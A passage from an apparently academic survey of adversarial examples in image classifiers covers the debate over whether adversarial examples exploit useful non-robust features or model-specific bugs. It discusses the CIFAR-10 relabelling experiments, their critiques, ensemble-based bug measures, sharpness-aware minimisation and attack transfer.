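The geometry of high-dimensional inputs explains how many tiny changes can add up, but not why training produces a network that is sensitive to them. Standard training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, so Ilyas and colleagues argue that it learns the non-robust features in ordinary images along with the patterns that people use. It does not favour a tail or a pair of ears over any other equally predictive pattern. On this view, an adversarial example fools a network because it contains real evidence for the wrong class that people cannot see.

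### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions assume two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ge\rho ,$$

which means that it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if it remains useful after an attacker has done the worst possible thing to every input:

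$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of permitted perturbations, such as all those within a given budget. A useful, non-robust feature is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho$ well above zero but fails the second condition for every $\gamma\ge0$. It is evidence for the correct class on ordinary inputs but becomes, on average, evidence against that class on attacked inputs.

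In this framework, a classifier adds up weighted features and uses the sign of the total to choose a class. The standard loss depends only on how well that total matches the labels of unaltered data, so it treats robust and non-robust features alike. Adversarial training measures the loss on attacked inputs, so it penalises reliance on non-robust features. This would explain why it lowers accuracy on unaltered data, since those features do help predict the label.

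Whether a feature is robust depends on $\Delta$, the set of allowed input changes, and people choose $\Delta$ to match the changes that they themselves ignore. The data do not determine that choice. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial examples as a fundamentally human phenomenon.

### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

The definitions grew out of a simple model by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label $y$ with probability $p=0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. If $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, guessing the label from the sign of a single weak feature gives the right answer only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation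 of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign gives the right answer about 99.9% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. Shifting each weak feature against the label by this amount turns its mean from $0.03y$ into $-0.03y$. The average is then wrong about 99.9% of the time, although each feature has moved by only 6% of its standard deviation. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign, and a classifier that used only this feature would be 95% accurate with or without the attack.

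The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues, but here the weights make sense because every weak feature carries information. High dimension matters because it lets a classifier reach high accuracy with even weaker features. With a million of them, a mean of 0.003 would be enough for the same accuracy, and the attacker would need a shift of only 0.006.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape the trade-off in this model. If a classifier errs on at most a share $e$ of ordinary inputs, its robust accuracy against a shift of $2\eta$ is at most

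$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e .$$

With $p=0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one that is 96% accurate has at most 76%. These limits come from the 5% of inputs whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier with an overall error rate of 1% can misclassify at most a fifth of these, so it must usually follow the weak features when they contradict the strong one. The attack creates the same contradiction in the other 95% of inputs by reversing their weak features. The classifier usually follows the weak features there too, so it is correct on at most a fifth of that 95%.

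More data would not help, because the trade-off is a property of the distribution, but adversarial training does. If the weak features have a mean of at least 0.04, a support vector machine (a common type of linear classifier) with standard training scores above 99% on ordinary inputs and below 1% on attacked ones. With adversarial training, it scores 95% on both. In this model, attacks also transfer between classifiers with standard training, because they all rely on the same weak features and the same shift fools them all.

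Linear classifiers on MNIST digits behaved similarly. Standard training gave weight even to features that hardly correlated with the label, while adversarial training did not. Tsipras and colleagues also got a robust classifier from standard training alone by using only the more predictive features. As they added less predictive ones, accuracy on unaltered images rose and robustness fell.

The model assumes that no classifier is both robust and highly accurate. This seems wrong for photographs, since people recognise them well despite small perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use brittle features that people disregard. They add that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, today's networks may get part of their accuracy from such features.

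### Two ways of measuring a step

Ilyas and colleagues analysed a second model, in which the inputs of the two classes form bell-shaped clouds with different centres but the same shape. The best classifier measures distance relative to the data's spread in each direction. Suppose the centres are 0.1 apart along some direction and the inputs have a standard deviation of only 0.01 along it. That direction separates the classes almost perfectly, because a step of 0.1 is ten standard deviations. But the attacker's changes are limited by their ordinary $\ell_2$ length, and by that measure the same step is tiny.

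They proved that the damage from an attack comes from the mismatch between these two measures of distance. For a given total variance, the damage is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions. Adversarial training still finds the true centres of the classes, but it overestimates the spread in the narrow directions. The classifier then relies less on directions that are informative but that a small change can reverse.

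Tanay and Griffin described decision boundaries that tilt along the same kind of narrow direction, in which the data vary little. They attributed excessive tilting to overfitting, but in this model the boundary would tilt even if the classifier were fitted to the exact data distribution.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 from a network's features

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets in which only some patterns predict the label. They made the "robustified" set, mentioned earlier, as follows:

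1. Train a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over all the values in an image, this is a change of about 2.3/255 to each.
2. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Adjust the pixels of the starting image by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same values as $x$ in the robust network's last layer before the output.
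4. Give the result the label $y$, and train a new network on all these images in the standard way.

The starting picture must be chosen at random so that its class is unrelated to $y$. Any pattern that the robust network ignores comes from this picture, and therefore cannot help to predict $y$. The control experiment used the same procedure with a standardly trained network in place of the robust one.

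| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ 0.25 | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robustified images gave much more robustness than standard training on the originals, though much less than adversarial training. Part of the shortfall arises because the network was tested on images unlike those it was trained on. In a version that started from random noise, robust accuracy at the smaller budget was 77% on the altered training images, 62% on altered test images and 48% on ordinary test images. The robustness also depends on the attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023)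 found little robustness under AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget.

The control images tend to look like their starting pictures, so their labels look wrong. Yet a network trained on them classified almost 88% of ordinary test images correctly. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to make the images.

The original team answered its critics in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They argue that no single ingredient of standard training, such as the optimiser or the architecture, makes networks vulnerable regardless of the data, because a network trained with all those ingredients on robustified images was still fairly robust.

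### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues built two other training sets to test whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify ordinary images. For the random-target set, they picked a class $t$ at random for each training image. They then altered the image with 100 steps of PGD, within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, to make a standard network classify it as $t$, and labelled the result $t$. A typical result looks to a person like an unchanged picture of a dog, but has the label "ship". They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

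The fixed-target set differs only in the choice of $t$, which is always the next class in the list. Every aeroplane gets the label "automobile", every automobile the label "bird", and so on. Visible features now lead to the wrong class, so a network that learned to recognise aeroplanes by their wings would call them automobiles and fail the test. The table also includes Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects.

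| Training set | Labels, as a person sees them | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target | unrelated to the picture | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-target | always one class off | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected separately, the networks reached 55% for the random-target set and 44% for the fixed-target one, almost as high as on the original test images. Quirks of those images therefore cannot explain the result.

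At least some of what PGD adds to an image must be useful for classifying ordinary images, because a new network trained on the altered images did much better than chance on ordinary ones. Suppose the standard network's weakness were merely a flaw, that is, a large weight on some pattern irrelevant to new images. PGD would exploit that pattern, and the new network would learn to rely on it from the altered images. It would then do no better than chance on ordinary images.

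Ilyas and colleagues also scored the fixed-target network against shifted labels, which count "automobile" as the right answer for an aeroplane. It got 16.2%, compared with 43.7% on the true labels, so it had relied more on the invisible patterns than on the visible ones. When they used an adversarially trained network to make the fixed-target set, the result was the opposite, with the new network scoring 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones.

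The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test and criticise the work. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that two initially sceptical commenters independently rebuilt the non-robust sets and reproduced the effect, and that no replication attempt failed. But the preference for invisible patterns is less general than the effect itself. One of the two commenters, Nakkiran (2019), made fixed-target sets with larger budgets in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. With an $\ell_2$ attack, his network scored 33.2% on the true labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones. With an $\ell_\infty$ attack at 8/255, it scored 23.7% and 40.4%, so the visible features had more influence.

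### Do separately trained networks share these features?

If non-robust features belong to the data, networks trained on different samples should learn similar ones, and an attack on one network should work on others. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained a network of each architecture on a fixed-target set made with ResNet-50, a residual network, and measured its accuracy on ordinary images. They also trained a second network of each architecture in the standard way and measured how often adversarial examples made for ResNet-50 fooled it. The architectures that were more accurate after training on the altered images were also fooled more often.

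This fits the theory, but there are only five data points, and a general similarity to ResNet-50 could explain both measurements. Nakkiran provides better support, having constructed adversarial examples that hardly transfer to other networks and found that a network trained on them learns almost nothing about the true classes.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found a more complicated pattern. They generated targeted attacks on ImageNet pictures, with a budget of 16/255, from a ResNet-50 with standard training and from others adversarially trained with various $\ell_2$ budgets. They then counted how often other networks gave the answer the attacker wanted.

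| Source network (ResNet-50) | VGG16, a convolutional network | ViT, a vision transformer | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, budget 0.1 | 78.8% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial training, budget 1 | 62.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Training with a budget of 0.1, which is tiny for pictures of this size, nearly doubled the attacks' success rate against VGG16 and raised it more than eightfold against ViT. With much larger training budgets, the attacks transferred less well. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust source network does not use many of the non-robust features that the other networks use, so attacks on it do not change those features.

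They also altered one image until the source network's last layer before the output responded to it as it did to a second, unrelated image, and then checked whether other networks responded alike to the altered image and the second one. The other networks mostly did not when the source network had standard training, but did so considerably more when it was slightly robust. Springer and colleagues conclude that two standard networks may share few features, and that attacks transfer between them because of a slight overlap or a few very vulnerable features.

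This weakens the simple version of the theory, in which any two networks learn much the same non-robust features. It also makes the distinction between robust and non-robust features less clear. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), an earlier paper from the same group, presents evidence that some non-robust features respond to the same patterns in the data as robust ones. The perturbation that changes such a feature looks like noise, but the feature may still detect something a person would recognise.

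### Leaked features and copied networks

Critics proposed two other explanations for why a network can learn from labels that look wrong. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that the attack adds faint traces of robust features to the altered images. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a perfectly robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can change by only 0.1. In the random-target set, half the cats get the label "dog", so at first the feature has no relation to the new labels. The attack then moves the feature by 0.1 towards the new label in every image. Cats labelled "cat" now have a value of 1.1 and cats labelled "dog" a value of 0.9, and the feature has an average correlation of 0.1 with the labels. A network that learns this correlation will associate positive values with "cat", which is correct for ordinary images.

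The trick fails in the fixed-target set because every cat there has the label "dog" and a feature value of 0.9. The feature therefore strongly indicates the wrong class, and the attack is too weak to change that.

Goh measured the leak with ten features from a robust linear classifier. A linear model that used only these features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images after training on the random-target set, and 6.81% after training on the fixed-target set. He compares the first figure with 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result. The matching CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so robust features can account for a larger part of the random-target result than his comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also only a lower bound, because non-linear features might leak more. A control by Ilyas and colleagues supports Goh's finding, since a random-target set made with a robust network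 still gave 25.2% accuracy. The random-target result is therefore weak evidence for non-robust features. The leak does not undermine the fixed-target result, and Goh thought it plausible that non-robust features account for most of that result.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) gave a different explanation. When a trained network supplies the labels or the perturbations, information about that network gets into the dataset, and a new network trained on it can partly copy the first. Researchers call this distillation, and Wallace showed that it works without any perturbation. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two rounds, by which point it was right about 63% of the time, and had it label the training images. He threw away every image it had labelled correctly. A new network trained on the remaining 18,768 images, all with wrong labels, scored 49.7% on the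 real test.

In another experiment, a network trained to recognise MNIST digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on these pictures and labels correctly classified 91.04% of real digits, although its training data contained no pictures of digits.

Engstrom and colleagues accept much of this. The new network cannot be copying the old one's weights, since their results hold across architectures. It can copy the old one's features, which they say is their own hypothesis. In Wallace's experiment, the half-trained network might have classified a horse on grass as a frog because it associated green with frogs. That association is wrong for the horse but useful in general, and the new network learns it. If the old network's features had been useless on new images, a network that copied them would have been useless too.

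The two sides seem to disagree mainly about what to call the effect, but the experiments differ in where the information came from. Wallace's labels came from a network and carried the information themselves. In the fixed-target set, the labels follow a rule that doesn't depend on any network, so whatever the new network learned about the true classes must have come from the perturbations. Wallace is right that learning from wrong labels does not in itself require adversarial perturbations, but the fixed-target experiment still shows that such perturbations contain useful information.

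### How well do the definitions capture the idea?

The formal definition has problems of its own. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for non-robust features among linear functions $f(x)=a\cdot x$, scaled to unit variance. For these, usefulness under attack splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

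The first term is the ordinary correlation with the label. The second is the most the attacker can subtract from it. Here $\|a\|_*$ measures how far a permitted change can move $a\cdot x$, and $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the standard deviation of $a\cdot x$ over the data. Goh computed both terms for the main directions of variation in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. The directions that were easy to attack were also poor predictors, and no single direction stood out as both useful and non-robust.

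However, he could construct such features in two ways. One was to add up many weak, fragile directions, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. The other, which he calls contamination, was to mix a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Suppose the robust feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the label and the attacker can't change it, while the useless one has a correlation of 0 and the attacker can move it by 2. If the two are uncorrelated, their sum divided by $\sqrt2$ has unit variance and a correlation of 0.57 with the label, which falls to −0.85 under attack. The mixture therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature, even though all its useful information comes from the robust one.

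Contamination cannot explain the fixed-target result. If it were the explanation, the attack would reverse only the useless part of the mixture. The useful part would still be paired with the wrong label, so the new network would fail on ordinary images. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that their experiments support a stronger claim than their definition expresses, and they agree with Goh that the field needs a better definition.

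Nakkiran went further and called the definition vacuous. He argues that under this definition every distribution has non-robust features, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. For instance, if there are gaps between real images, one can define a function that gives the right answer on every real image and the opposite answer on slightly altered ones. That function is useful and non-robust, but we learn nothing about the images from it. Whether non-robust features matter then depends on which functions a network can learn.

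This is a fair criticism of the formula, but it barely weakens the fixed-target experiment, which concerns patterns that real networks learned from real images. Engstrom and colleagues, the original team, also concede the main point. In a list of "non-claims", they say they did not mean that adversarial examples result purely from the dataset. A useful non-robust feature may exist in the data without every model learning it, and some may be learnable only by certain architectures. They also say they did not rule out that adversarial examples can be bugs. They claim that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because networks would still learn fragile but useful features.

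### Are the features useful for anything except predicting labels?

Li and colleagues object that a feature should not count as truly useful if it helps only with supervised learning, which is training on labelled examples. They trained networks without labels on robustified sets and on non-robust sets like Ilyas and colleagues' control images. They used three methods: contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match two views of the same image; masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion, which teaches it to remove added noise. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to each network's internal features and compared its accuracy with that of the same method on the original images.

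On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the original accuracy under every training method, while non-robust features kept as little as 31%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, non-robust features kept 64.5% of the original accuracy under supervised learning but 14.1% under diffusion. Li and colleagues call non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts", patterns that work only for the kind of training that produced them.

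Part of this result is unsurprising, because each non-robust image shows one thing and carries a faint pattern that points to the label of another. Training a network to fill in patches encourages it to model the visible picture, but gives it little incentive to keep a faint pattern linked to a label that is not used in training. Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as correlation with the label, and low scores under other kinds of training do not show that this correlation is absent.

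Another experiment by Li and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They used a network trained by contrastive learning to make a non-robust set. Contrastive learning on this set gave an accuracy of 60.0%, but supervised learning gave only 18.7%, even though supervised learning rewards any pattern that predicts the label. They also found that adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. This is further evidence that what a network learns depends on the training method as well as the data.

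The poor transfer between methods, however, came partly from the way Li and colleagues computed the attacks. Attacks computed with the full contrastive objective reduced accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler objective, which just pushes the network's internal response to an image away from the original response, reduced it to 33.2%.

### A test on medical images

Most of this evidence comes from everyday photographs, but *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of small medical images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and ultrasound scans. The experiment used a convolutional network and a budget of 4/255. On all five sets, a network trained only on the altered images did clearly better than chance on ordinary ones. Accuracy, averaged over classes, was 59.2% on tissue slides,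 where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%.

These figures probably overstate what non-robust features can do. Mouton and colleagues describe the altered sets as having no useful signal except non-robust features, but they used random targets, and Goh had shown that robust features can leak into sets made that way. Repeating the experiment with fixed targets would show how much of the accuracy comes from leakage.

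Their other experiments don't depend on that assumption. Compared with standard training, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1% on the tissue slides and from 82.9% to 72.6% on the retinal scans, as expected under the theory that networks lose useful evidence when they give up fragile features. But on copies of the test images with blur, noise, changed contrast and similar defects, adversarial training raised accuracy from 24.9% to 45.8% on the tissue slides and from 27.7% to 60.9% on the retinal scans.

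Mouton and colleagues attribute the standard networks' drop in performance on the degraded images to their reliance on non-robust features. That is plausible, but adversarial training changes more about a network than which features it uses. They also did not try the simpler remedy of adding blurred and noisy images to standard training, which they acknowledge might narrow the gap. The pneumonia X-rays were an exception, because adversarial training brought no advantage when those images were degraded.

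## Adversarial examples that carry no useful pattern

The experiments with relabelled images show that PGD usually adds useful patterns to an image, but they don't show that an attack needs these patterns. A network might also react wrongly to some changes just because of the parameter values training happened to produce. Nakkiran found a way to produce adversarial examples of this kind. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) proposed a measure of how often ordinary attacks produce them.

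### What counts as a bug

An adversarial bug is an adversarial example that exploits a flaw in one trained model rather than a predictive pattern in the data. Suppose an attacker wants a network to call a picture of a dog an aeroplane. The attacker could make the picture very slightly bluer. Aeroplanes usually appear against the sky, so blue is real evidence for "aeroplane", and this attack uses a non-robust feature. The attacker could instead create a bug by changing a scatter of pixels that this network associates with aeroplanes, although they have nothing to do with aeroplanes in any photograph. A person would notice neither change, and both fool the network, but only the blue tint would help a new network classify ordinary pictures.

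The definition requires that the pattern does not predict the label and that only one model has the weakness. These two properties usually occur together, but they don't have to.

### Fooling one network and not ten others

Nakkiran attacked a ResNet18, a small residual network, that he had trained on CIFAR-10. He also trained ten more from different random starting parameters. Ordinary targeted PGD lowers the attacked network's loss $L(f,x,t)$ for the target class $t$. He added a second term, so that the search minimised

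$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y).$$

The added term is small when the ten other networks $f_i$ still give the correct label $y$. A blue tint would push those networks towards "aeroplane" too and raise this term, so the search has to find a change that fools $f$ alone.

He then counted how often a newly trained ResNet18, which he had not used in the search, predicted the target class. He also repeated the fixed-target experiment, which shifts every label to the next class in the list.

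| Attack and budget | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network | Retrained network, true labels | Retrained network, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's method, $\ell_2$ 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

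The score of 2.5% is well below chance because the retrained network had learned from what the pictures visibly show.

The added term may have contributed to this low score. It pushes the search to strengthen the features of the true class, which the fixed-target set then pairs with the wrong label. Crawford and colleagues removed this problem by repeating the experiment with random targets, so that the new label had no relation to the original class. Training on ordinary PGD examples gave 62.0% accuracy on real images, compared with 11.3% for Nakkiran's kind. Nakkiran's examples therefore contain almost nothing that a new network of this type can use.

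Nakkiran concluded that "standard PGD finds features, but bugs are abundant as well". He also used artificial images of black and white squares to show that fitting wrong labels can make a network fragile.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted that such bugs exist but argued that the result strengthens their case, because when Nakkiran stopped the examples from transferring between networks, he also removed what a new network could learn from them. His examples fell on the trend line of their graph comparing transfer and learnability for different architectures. This is a fair point, but the design of the experiment makes the link likely. Nakkiran's search avoids anything that ten ResNet18s respond to, and another ResNet18 will probably respond to much the same things. The result is weaker evidence about networks of a very different design.

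### Measuring how other networks react

Crawford and colleagues wanted to classify individual adversarial examples. For each network they attacked, they trained four others in the same way from different random starting parameters, and averaged the class probabilities that these four assign to an image. If $\tilde f(x)$ is this average, their measure is

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x+\delta)\big)}{\rho_{y,t}} .$$

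$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is 0 when they are identical. The divisor $\rho_{y,t}$ is the average distance between the ensemble's outputs for two unaltered images, one from the true class and one from the class the attack produced. Without this divisor, networks that give more confident answers would get larger distances. A value of 1 means the attack affected the ensemble as much as swapping the dog for a real aeroplane would. A value near 0 means the attack hardly changed the other networks' outputs, and Crawford and colleagues treat the example as a bug.

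They report the share of successful attacks with a normalised distance below 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, and even 0.10 is a strict limit. Suppose the ensemble gives "dog" a probability of 90% for images of dogs and 10% for images of aeroplanes, with "aeroplane" as the only alternative. An attack that lowers the probability for a dog from 90% to 80% has a normalised distance of about 0.16, so it would not count as a bug even though the ensemble still gives the right answer.

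The measure assumes that whatever separately trained networks share comes from the data. To check this, Crawford and colleagues altered the adversarial examples with the same random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they had applied to the training images. A network trained this way should learn features that survive such changes, so an attack built on those features should survive them too. With a budget of 16/255, 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept their target label after the changes. Only 3.9% of examples made with Nakkiran's method did, and 85.7% went back to the correct label.

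That is a large difference, but Nakkiran's method probably exaggerates it. His added term pushes the picture towards its true class, so if a crop or rotation disturbs the fragile part of the change, the rest favours the correct answer. The test also compared ordinary attacks with deliberately built bugs, rather than with the ones PGD produces by itself at small budgets.

### From bugs to features as the budget grows

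The table gives results for ResNet50 networks on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of targeted PGD. In each cell, the first number is robust accuracy and the second is the share of successful attacks with a distance below 0.10, both in per cent.

| Training | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.5 / 64.3 | 3.7 / 39.6 | 0.7 / 14.5 | 0.7 / 0.2 | | |
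| Sharpness-aware | 79.1 / 27.8 | 7.5 / 16.2 | 0.7 / 3.8 | 0.6 / 0.2 | | |
| Adversarial | | | 78.8 / 42.8 | 61.6 / 36.6 | 14.2 / 24.5 | 1.4 / 3.5 |
| Standard, on robustified images | | 42.2 / 40.3 | 9.3 / 30.9 | 2.0 / 9.6 | | |

For the network with standard training, most successful attacks are bugs when the perturbation limit is 1/255, but almost none are when it is 8/255. Crawford and colleagues infer that a bug often needs a smaller change than a non-robust feature does, and that PGD tends to use non-robust features once the limit is large enough.

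These are shares of successful attacks, and few attacks succeed at 1/255. Since this network is 94.1% accurate on unaltered images, bugs fool it on roughly 18% of test images at 1/255, 36% at 3/255 and hardly any at 8/255. But the network still has flaws at 8/255, where Nakkiran's method found a bug for nearly every image. PGD continues after it has fooled the network, and the extra steps add evidence for the target class, so the same image can count as a bug at a small budget and as a feature at a large one.

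Adversarial training protects against both. At 3/255, the adversarially trained network lost only 4.6 points of its 87.8% clean accuracy, so bugs can have fooled it on at most about 5% of images. Adversarial training also made the features harder to change. Crawford and colleagues estimated the smallest change that manipulates them by computing attacks on the ensemble and checking whether these also fooled the original network. The average was about 3/255 per pixel value after standard training and 13/255 after adversarial training. The larger average explains why bugs make up over a third of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network at 8/255. Most attacks of that size are too weak to change its features, so the few that succeed often exploit a bug.

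### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that looks for parameters whose neighbours also work well:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\nu\|\le r} L(\theta+\nu,x,y)\Big].$$

The formula resembles that of adversarial training, but the worst-case change $\nu$ applies to the network's parameters, not the image. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) reported that SAM makes networks more robust than standard training does, without lowering their clean accuracy. Their later paper with others, *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024), suggested that SAM teaches a network more robust features.

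Crawford and colleagues found otherwise. After training with SAM, the average change needed to manipulate features was still about 3/255, while the share of adversarial examples at 1/255 that were bugs fell from 64.3% to 27.8%. If the SAM network was also about 94% accurate on unaltered images, bugs fooled the network on 18% of images without SAM and 4% with it, while attacks that use features stayed at 10% or 11%. The whole gain in robustness at 1/255 would then come from removing bugs. This would also explain why SAM doesn't reduce accuracy on unaltered images, since removing bugs takes nothing useful from the network.

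SAM seems to give real but small protection. Robust accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1%, but at 5/255 the SAM network was no more robust than the standard one. Crawford and colleagues also trained the ensemble with SAM, which may have made the separately trained networks more alike. More attacks would then transfer, and fewer would count as bugs, but that alone would not raise robust accuracy.

They plotted the loss for the target class around a few altered images. The bugs lay in narrow dips, and the examples that used features lay in broad ones, like those around ordinary images. This fits the result of the augmentation test, because a small random change is enough to move an image out of a narrow dip. They suggest that sharpness is central to why bugs exist, though the plots alone show only that the two occur together.

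### Why "robust" data leave networks vulnerable

Ilyas and colleagues had obtained a fairly robust network by standard training on robustified images. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, their network classified 84.5% of unaltered images correctly but only 2.0% of images attacked at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the repeat used a larger attack. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, more than three times the largest budget in the original experiment. At 3/255, the new network scored 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for standard training on the original images.

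Li and colleagues had taken a similar gap as a sign that vulnerability does not come from the data alone, and that the model itself needs protection. Perhaps robustified images remove the non-robust features but leave the bugs. If so, most successful attacks on the new network should hardly affect the ensemble. But at 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks had a distance below 0.10. Bugs by this definition account for at most about 8 of the 60 points that separate the two networks.

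Crawford and colleagues concluded that the non-robust features had come back. To check, they used the new network to make another altered dataset by the same procedure. The resulting images looked like their starting pictures, as images made with a standard network do, whereas images made with an adversarially trained network visibly resemble the class on their label. The researchers favour the explanation that robust features can consist of many fragile ones, an idea they take partly from *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. On this account, standard training on robustified images does not force a network to combine the fragile features in the robust way.

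One weakness of this evidence is that the networks in the ensemble had also trained on robustified images, so their shared reactions may partly reflect quirks that the procedure left in those images. Either way, the robustified set contains more than the robust features its name suggests. Part of Li and colleagues' claim still holds. Standard training on the same images produced different features from those of the adversarially trained network used to make them, so the data alone did not determine what the network learned.

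### Is failure to transfer a sound criterion?

When a change to an image fools one network and not another, the two networks must compute different functions near that image. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise with two networks that represent images differently but always give the same output. One computes $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation and $w$ its output weights. The other has the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the output weights $Q^{T}w$, for some invertible matrix $Q$. The matrix cancels out in the output, so any attack on the input does the same harm to both networks.

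If an attack instead adds the same $\delta$ to both networks' internal representations, the outputs change by $w\cdot\delta$ and $w\cdot Q\delta$, which are generally unequal. When $Q$ is a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the strongest attack on one network has on average only about 3.5% as much effect on the other, and half the time that effect is in the wrong direction. Two networks with identical weaknesses can therefore seem to share none. Gupta and colleagues likewise found that, between ten separately trained ResNet18s, changes to the pixels transferred well but changes to internal layers mostly did not. Transfer is therefore informative about bugs only if the attack changes the input.

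Even then, a transfer test shows only whether networks differ. The difference could be a flaw in one network or something useful that the other has not learned. Successful transfer could likewise mean that the networks share a useful feature or a flaw.

Networks could share a flaw because of their architecture. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020) argues that convolutional networks favour fine, rapidly varying patterns because each filter covers only a small patch of the image. A filter that small necessarily responds to a wide range of frequencies. Vision transformers showed much less of this bias, though they were still vulnerable. If all convolutional networks overreact to a fine pattern unrelated to any class, attacks that use it will transfer among them, and Crawford and colleagues' measure will count it as a feature. But the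 pattern is useless for the task, so it doesn't meet the definition of a non-robust feature. It isn't quite a bug either, because a whole family of networks overreacts to it.

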